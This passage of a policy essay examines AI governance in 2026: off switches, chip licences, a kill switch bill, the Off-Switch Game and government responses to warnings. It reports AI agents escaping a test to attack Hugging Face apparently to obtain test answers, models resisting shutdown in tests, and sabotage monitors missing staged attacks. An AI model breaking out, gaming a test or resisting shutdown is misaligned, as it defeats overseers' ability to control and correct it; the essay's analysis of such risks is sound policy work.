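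This is still some way from a settled rule. According to Huxiu, no government has outlawed the research, and scientists disagree about banning it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) applies the timing condition sensibly, recommending that American policymakers start on laws and treaties now, because these take so long, and treat defences against a mirror organism as a limited backup.

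Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer not to restrict AI because of speculative risks. The risk from mirror life is also highly speculative, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. The biologists still accepted limits based on theory and indirect evidence, which shows that experts can sometimes be persuaded without a disaster.

But mirror life is easy to give up. Hardly anyone expects to make money from a self-replicating mirror cell. Chemists can go on making individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs and, according to the United Nations University, carry little risk. AI has no line as clear as the one between a molecule and an organism that reproduces. The Future of Life Institute would draw the line at AI that improves itself, but companies already use AI to help build the next model, and they can cross such a line gradually.

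### An AI inspector

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In a passage that also covered nuclear arms, he said some weapons were so powerful that if anyone used them "the world literally might come to an end" (The Washington Times, 2025). So he accepted that some dangers leave no second chance, a year before he told GB News that there would always be something to stop the machines. He also acknowledged in the speech that AI could be dangerous, though he was mainly interested in it as a remedy.

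*A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), a post on a chemical and biological disarmament blog, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. But the proposal seemed to end more than twenty years of American opposition to verifying compliance with the treaty, so Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to stop picking over the details and use the political opening.

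AI could probably help by comparing trade records, satellite pictures and scientific papers, and flagging sites that deserve a closer look. But it couldn't show what was happening inside a locked building, so somebody would still have to persuade governments to let inspectors in. It would also be hard to build a system that, in Trump's words, "everyone can trust", because Russia and China would have to rely on one that an American company had probably built. To trust its findings, they would need a way to check the AI itself, and researchers are still working on that.

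AI may also make attacks harder to prevent. In June 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their online orders and keep records. The signatories warned that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In November the NIH told the researchers it funds that, starting in July 2027, they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. That will help, but the requirement covers only NIH-funded researchers, and people seeking to make biological weapons are unlikely to be among them.

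The July policy on dangerous research mostly does not regulate purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new organisms. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the result. That is a reasonable point to start regulating if the danger comes from laboratory work, but it is less reassuring if the design itself is dangerous, because anybody can copy a file. A White House group will watch how AI and biology develop together.

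### Could AI companies do the same?

AI researchers have long admired Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI. Two of them were that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that self-improving AI should be strictly controlled. The endorsers included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. No funder like the NIH backed the principles, and developers kept racing.

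In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter's supporters pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including gain-of-function research. None of the leading companies stopped. Berg and his colleagues had offered to stop their own experiments, but most of the letter's signatories were asking other people to stop theirs.

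Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development was closer to Berg's letter, because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down. But a company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to a rival within months. In a small exception, Anthropic later decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The biologists competed too, for prizes and patents, but coming second didn't threaten their universities' survival.

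In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it is too late once company scientists dominate a field. By that standard, the time for an AI Asilomar passed years ago. Berg may have been too pessimistic, since DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, although it had substitutes to sell.

The anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 was a limited test of whether a broader agenda can work. About 300 people discussed the future of biotechnology, including mirror life, AI and biological weapons, which Baltimore had set aside at the first meeting fifty years earlier. They produced separate appeals rather than a single set of rules. This fits the view that the first meeting succeeded because it was narrow, but participants in the second were under much less pressure to agree because nobody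 had asked them to end a moratorium.

One person can break a pause that nearly everyone supports. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced that he had done it, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment put a few children at risk, and other scientists largely kept to the norm afterwards. One company that ignored a pause on superintelligence could do far more damage, and might even destroy the courts that would otherwise punish it.

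The American government has more power over AI companies than the NIH had over biologists, if it chooses to use it. In June 2026 it made Anthropic take models offline within days, whereas the NIH could only have withdrawn funding. Bringing in other countries would be harder. In 1974 British funders backed the pause within weeks of Berg's letter, because they trusted the scientists who asked for it and did not think the Americans were trying to get ahead. An American president who asked Beijing to pause AI, or a Chinese president who asked Washington, would have to overcome that suspicion.

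## Is there anything that could stop an advanced AI system?

Companies can shut off AI models that they run on their own computers. Anthropic received a US government order about two of its newest models at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, and announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The "something" that Trump promised therefore exists in at least one form, but nobody has yet demonstrated an off switch for a powerful system that has spread to other computers or resists being stopped.

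### Five kinds of off switch

| Off switch | Who holds it | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting one program | The business that runs the agent | One agent or task | Other agents that use the same model |
| Withdrawing credentials | Whoever controls the accounts the agent uses | Its access to email, money or databases | Anything it can do without those accounts |
| Shutting down a data centre | The owner, or a government that can compel the owner | Every model running there | Copies in other places |
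| Chips that need a licence | The chip maker, a regulator or several parties together | Any model on chips whose licence has run out | Models on chips without the feature |
| A legal order to a company | A government | Models that the company itself runs | Foreign companies, stolen copies and downloaded models |

Of the five, only chip licences would work no matter who has a copy of the model, because they act on the hardware. But they are also the only one that nobody can yet use on a frontier model.

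Businesses can already buy tools, such as Salesforce's MuleSoft product, that halt an agent and block its credentials so that other systems no longer accept them. Axios quotes Salesforce as saying that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but this is a seller's claim about a tool for ordinary business software.

OpenAI rewrote its emergency procedure after its models broke into Hugging Face. A separate AI system now monitors the agents and alerts staff when one appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases.

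Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors notice sabotage at all. Axios reports that in ten trials with 40 staged attacks, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten and caught only eight of them in all ten. Those figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the current monitors may be better.

Shutting down a data centre is the modern equivalent of pulling Obama's power cord. The owner can do this, but would also have to turn off the backup batteries and generators. The larger drawback is that many data centres serve thousands of customers, so a shutdown could also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payment system. A company that runs its model at several sites would have to shut down all of them.

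### The order of 12 June

The government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. It did not tell the company to shut anything down, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for everybody.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that might help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent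 such letters about chips for China, but never one this broad.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It replied that the example it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It obeyed, but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from every leading developer. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and open process.

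The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In return, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its future frontier models before release. Bove also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the order's legal force probably mattered.

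This was an easy case because the models did not resist and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect.

### Chips that need a licence

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a switch for cases where nobody can rely on the company. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a security module on every AI chip made for data centres. The module would check that the chip's basic software is up to date and that the chip has a valid *operating licence*, a digital key that expires after a set time. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue new keys, and the module would stop the chip from working if it did not have a valid one.

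The main attraction is that the chip stops unless somebody renews its licence. Officials could stop a runaway system by declining to renew the licences, without having to find the system or send it a command. How well this works depends on how long each licence lasts. With a 30-day licence, a dangerous system might keep running for up to 30 days. With a one-hour licence, it would stop much sooner, but a technical fault at the licensing office would also stop a hospital's system.

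Much of the technology exists. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could fix this in 18 months to four years. Even if they had started at once, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028, and replacing the chips already in data centres would then take several more years.

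CNAS was thinking mainly of people smuggling American chips into China, not of AI escaping control. A scheme to stop smuggling can work even if some chips get through. It would also need only a few governments to agree, because a few allied countries control the supply chain for the best chips. But it would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

Whoever issues the licences could switch off other people's economies. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could require cryptographic approval from several parties. If five governments all had to approve each renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If three approvals were enough, no single government could cut off the others, but three would have to refuse to stop a dangerous system.

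Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said in April 2026 that AI chips already have the hardware security that lets people shut down a lost iPhone remotely. He added that the institute had "prototyped these capabilities itself" and that Nvidia could surely do the same at scale. The institute has published a proof of concept, made with the start-up Mithril Security, in which the owner of a valuable model leases it to a customer it does not trust. This may not be the prototype Aguirre meant. The proof of concept shows that hardware can help enforce rules on how somebody uses a model, but it falls well short of showing that hardware could stop a powerful system running on thousands of chips.

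Nvidia has said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want a product that the US government can turn off. A hostile government that stole the keys could also use them, which is a security reason to object. CNAS replies that licences would not require secret monitoring or an insecure back door.

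Congress has so far been wary of kill switches in chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify where their advanced chips are, and in July 2026 senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). To reassure Nvidia, supporters say in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause they quote only prevents the bill from being read as requiring one.

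### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different bill in the House of Representatives that would put the duty on AI companies. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), no rule at the time required developers of powerful models to be able to shut them down.

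The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order a response proportionate to the danger, from a slowdown to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

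The department could issue an order only if it determined that an incident had already happened. But the definition is broad. It includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, and also sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. So officials could act on a warning sign before anyone died, if they heard about it in time.

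A company could appeal, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's trained parameters, which sensibly makes a mistaken shutdown reversible. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. That would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, which is about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would take in over $20 million a day, so it might lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

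The bill covers only systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, that the company offers to others through an online service or something similar, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory that gives away an open-weight model and earns little from it would be outside the law. Officials could narrow this gap, because they would have to revise the definitions every year and consider how companies release their models. They could not narrow it for copies that people have already downloaded.

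Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and applies to systems offered to others. A lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines one kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment, but the model's unreleased status would still be a problem. The shutdown promise that developers made in Paris in November does cover models they use only in-house, but nobody can fine them for breaking it.

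The bill probably also would not have authorised the June order to Anthropic, since officials were worried about a way of misusing the models and had not reported an incident. In that case, the government would have had to rely on the export law again.

Supporters make a commercial argument as well as a safety one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if its maker can stop it. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems.

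In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January. AP reported in September that the leader of the House Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, called action on AI a "high priority", while the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted Trump to take the lead rather than Congress. Trump had said in April that there should be a kill switch.

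### Would a machine let people switch it off?

This section has so far assumed that the machine does nothing to avoid being switched off. In tests, however, AI models have sometimes resisted being shut down, as Semafor noted when Lieu introduced his bill. A system doesn't need to fear death to resist, because staying on helps it with almost any task. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, can't do it once somebody has switched it off.

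*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. It describes a robot that wants only what is good for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. When the robot is considering an action, it can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to object, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

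Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two choices are worth:

**act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4**

**propose it and wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8**

Waiting is better because a well-informed person will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, which turns the −20 into 0. The robot gains 4 by keeping its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

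The proof's most important assumption is that the robot's only goal is to give the person what they want. A robot that gets its +10 for finishing the task, whether or not the person wants it done, gains nothing by allowing a veto and can lose the 10.

The person also has to judge well. Suppose they make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which falls below 4 once *e* exceeds a third. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

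When a robot is confident, it takes far fewer human mistakes to make waiting the worse choice. If it is 99% sure that an action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 9.9. If the person is wrong just one time in fifty, acting at once is better. This is a serious problem with a superintelligent machine, because adults might understand its plans about as well as the toddler understands driving. Ignoring people may do no harm if the machine is right about its plans, but if it is overconfident, people have lost their means of correcting it.

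Waiting is also worthwhile only if the delay does little harm. In the first example, the delay can't reduce the payoff by more than 4. An agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour can't ask a person about each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that their robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might have less reason to keep the switch working.

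Later work makes the conditions more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original paper's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's decision as a message about their preferences, and repeats the warning that a robot defers less if it is too sure of what people want and thinks they are irrational.

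Developers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Companies that compete on usefulness may therefore prefer a more confident robot. Companies also don't build today's language models around an explicit estimate of what people want, so the game is a proposal for designers and can't be used to predict how current products will behave.

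### Who would press it?

A switch can stop a dangerous system only if somebody notices the danger, has the authority to act and accepts the losses from stopping. On 6 July 1988, for example, an explosion set fire to the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The managers of two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, knew about the fire and could stop pumping oil, but they kept sending it through connected pipelines for some time, and it helped to feed the fire. Stopping production was expensive, and the manager on Claymore wanted approval from his company onshore. The disaster killed 167 men, and the public inquiry criticised the delay.

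American air traffic controllers did much better on 11 September 2001. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. Nobody had given such an order before, and he did not wait for permission. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

Sliney used his own authority, while the manager on Claymore thought he needed somebody else's. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible way to avoid the Claymore problem, because its staff need a reason to keep the agents running rather than a reason to stop them. Sliney also had pilots who already knew how to land and enough runways for all of them. There may be no equivalent way to safely shut down an AI system that a hospital, a bank or an army depends on.

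In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally showed the harm that suddenly losing computer systems can do. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, hospitals postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Switching off a military system might be worse. If an army relied on AI to detect missiles, switching it off in a crisis would leave the army partly unable to see an attack coming while the enemy's system kept running.

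Even a good decision to stop an AI system will usually look like a mistake. If a shutdown costs $1 billion and a dangerous system would do $100 billion of damage, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. But an official who stops a system each time the chance is 2% will be acting on a false alarm 49 times out of 50, and may lose the job before stopping a system that is actually dangerous.

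Organisations can make a shutdown less disruptive if they prepare. The kill switch bill would have officials consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. To have a backup, a hospital would need to keep its older system working and train staff to use it, and pay for both every year even if the AI is never shut down.

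## Did governments act on the warnings of 2026, and what held them back?

Between April and September 2026, governments received four prominent warnings about advanced AI. They responded to most within a few months, but few of the responses forced a company to do anything. The events of that year are the best evidence so far on the first two premises of the remedy argument, that somebody will notice a problem and that people with power will act on it.

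### The warnings

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so they could look for flaws in their own products first. This was a nearly ideal warning, because the developer spotted the danger before release and gave defenders a head start.

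The July break-in at Hugging Face went much worse. OpenAI's agents first tried to get out of their test environment around 9 July, and they attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI didn't realise its agent was responsible until 16 July, after Hugging Face had published a blog post about the attack. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when the two companies first spoke on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day. These dates come from a Reuters investigation, summarised in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said the investigation contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

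The company that built the attacking agent learned of the attack about three days after it ended. It found out because the victim was another AI company, which could recognise the intruder as an autonomous agent. A small hospital might have taken much longer to do so. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

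The third warning came from Anthropic staff on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger backed him. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, added that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He also said senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views.

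Two weeks later, on 23 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took their case to the United Nations Security Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI." Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that governments could not ignore the companies "because they are right", as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

After that, no large government could plausibly claim it had not known about the warnings. The premise that people would notice dangerous systems held up fairly well in 2026, though in the most serious incident they noticed too late to prevent the damage.

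### How long the responses took

Each lag below is the time between a warning and the next official or company action that plausibly responded to it. For the July incident, the lags start on 21 July, when OpenAI made it public.

| Response | Date | Lag | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on testing frontier models | 2 June | 56 days after the Mythos announcement | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for companies |
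| European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act | 2 August | 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but a law of 2024 had fixed the date | Binding |
| White House accord with company heads | 29 September | 21 days after the staff warnings | Voluntary |
| US "Super Intelligence Force" | 4 October | 26 days after the staff warnings, 11 after the UN appeal | A coordinating body; no new rules for companies |
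| European requests for information | By 9 October | At most 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Binding |
| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | 83 days after the staff warnings | Voluntary |
| European investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | December 2026 or January 2027 | More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure | Only a reported plan |

These figures make the governments' response look faster than it was, because they measure only the time to a first step. The response lag, as defined for seat belts and leaded petrol, ends only when a remedy works at scale. Nobody has such a remedy for any of the four warnings, so the lag that began with Mythos had reached eight months by early December and was still growing.

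Congress reacted fastest but has achieved the least. Two members introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it was still in committee in late November.

### What the American measures require

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about hacking. Federal agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. They had 60 days to design a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

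The developer may also decline, and the order says explicitly that this part of it does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Ten days later the government made Anthropic restrict two of its models, probably under an export law. Officials were willing to compel a developer in one case but refused to write a general rule, which fits Trump's view that the guardrail is a president who steps in.

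The testing scheme probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme, and they were still working on it when the attack came. Even a finished scheme would give officials access to a model shortly before its developer shares it, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, the scheme could also miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

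Reactions to the order were still fairly warm. Anthony Aguirre called it "an important step in the right direction" in Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), but he wanted a compulsory review that could block a release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to redo something it had dismantled. His complaint was fair, because Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, had required developers to share their safety-test results. The new order made such sharing voluntary, despite three more years of evidence.

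The accord of 29 September followed a similar pattern. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads or senior executives of Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP, and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

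Outside audits could do real good, since an auditor might have asked OpenAI why nobody was watching its agents closely enough. But Trump and the company heads did not name a penalty for failing an audit. Amodei said at the same meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Five days later Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the force will coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World" and will protect Americans' interests. Protecting those interests could include safety, but the parts of the announcement that AP quoted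 do not mention it.

### What Europe can enforce

The European Union had a law ready. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. This is the best example in 2026 of building a remedy before the danger arrives, which is the surest way to shorten the later stages of a response. But the AI Office got its enforcement powers more than five years after the Act was proposed.

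Officials then used the powers fairly promptly. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Those are sensible questions after what happened in July. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

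On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The European Commission would confirm only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. The kill switch bill has a similar gap, because legislators on both sides of the Atlantic were thinking mainly of products that customers use, and the first serious escapes happened before there was a product.

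### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic was the only company to slow its own work publicly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the 83 days in the table shouldn't be read as how long the company took to react to its own staff.

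Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, known for a 2025 scenario about a rapid AI takeover, assessed the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals haven't stopped.

That figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes one responsible company can slow the field down. The delay could still be useful, because six weeks of extra security work may matter more than gaining three days. But if the estimate is about right, a pause has to include the other companies to gain substantial time, and only governments can require that.

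### Why governments did not require more

Rivalry with China was the most visible obstacle. Trump was going to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed the later version without a ceremony, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). The draft would have given officials 90 days with a new model rather than 30, according to The Washington Times (2026), which says that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed it and that OpenAI supported it. The White House withdrew the draft after Sacks urged Trump to reconsider, according to a Politico report cited in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

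A serious argument supports his caution. If rivals can match the best models within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan think, a three-month wait before each release could use up most of the American lead, and China would have promised nothing in return. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to promote open-source models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. An American official could reasonably conclude that restraint would only change who builds the dangerous system.

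The argument works better against a long pause than against the review Trump rejected in May. A company that waits 90 days to release a model can still use it internally and train the next one. Both versions of the review were also voluntary, so any company that feared losing ground could have skipped it.

The administration also had an economic reason to be careful about regulating AI. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and related infrastructure, and AP credits this investment with speeding up the economy and lifting the stock market. Many Americans have retirement savings in shares. Trump has said that AI and data centres could become more important to the economy than oil, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026). If a rule frightened investors, people could lose jobs and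 savings now, while the danger it was meant to reduce might never arrive.

But a rule about testing would not stop anyone from building a data centre, and the people asking for rules included the executives who were spending the money. Spending also grows every year, so if fear of a market fall is a good reason to wait in 2026, it will probably be a better one in 2027. Collingridge thought societies lose control of a technology in this way.

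Vice President Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging for regulation, and likened it to a Trojan horse. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of how businesses can gain from regulation that others support on moral grounds. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competition. AI regulation could similarly favor large companies, which can afford lawyers, auditors and a testing department, while a small rival or a group that gives its models away may not be able to. Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping the danger both to raise their valuations and to get rules that suit them.

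The reports about the May draft are some evidence against Vance's suspicion that regulation favors large AI companies. If it did, Musk and Zuckerberg would have had less reason to oppose even a voluntary scheme. But they may have expected the scheme to help OpenAI and Anthropic more than their own companies, so their opposition doesn't refute him. His suspicion is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, and to exempt small developers, as the kill switch bill does, but it's a weaker reason to have no rules.

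Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, deferred to the president. He told CNN in mid-September that Trump should "summon everyone together", and that they needed to "go in a big room, close the door, and sort this out". A president does have advantages over Congress here. He sees classified assessments, controls the agencies that would do the testing, and can bring six rival executives together within weeks, while a bill can take years. Congress might also write a technical rule badly and then be unable to agree on a correction.

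Sixteen days after that weekend, Johnson got his meeting and attended it. The meeting produced the accord, which shows the limits of this method. A president can collect promises and enforce existing laws, but generally needs Congress to create a new standing duty with penalties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked the administration for a classified briefing on its plans for testing models and defending against AI-enabled attacks, which could help Congress write such a law.

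Of the reasons governments held back, real uncertainty about what to require deserves the most respect. Axios, which took the September warnings seriously, also called them vague and impossible to validate. There is no agreed test to prove that a model won't escape or deceive its makers. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute complained that even the June order left it unclear how the NSA director would choose which models to examine. He feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. If legislators had fixed a test in 2024, models that can break into Hugging Face would probably pass it today.

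This is a reason not to write detailed safety standards too early, but it applies much less to simpler duties. A government can require a company to report an escape within days, let inspectors in and monitor its agents during tests without knowing how to align a superintelligence. Europe's difficulty with the research exemption also comes from uncertainty, since its legislators did not foresee where the first escapes would happen. A duty to report incidents wherever they occur would have covered those escapes.

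The change after Mythos suggests that American officials can overcome some of these obstacles. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the model as a challenge to the administration's earlier approach. China was as strong a rival in June as in March, and data centres were as expensive. But the danger from Mythos was specific, it threatened banks and government networks, and officials could say what they wanted done about it, none of which was true of the warnings about extinction.

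### What the public wanted

American voters did not hold the government back. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

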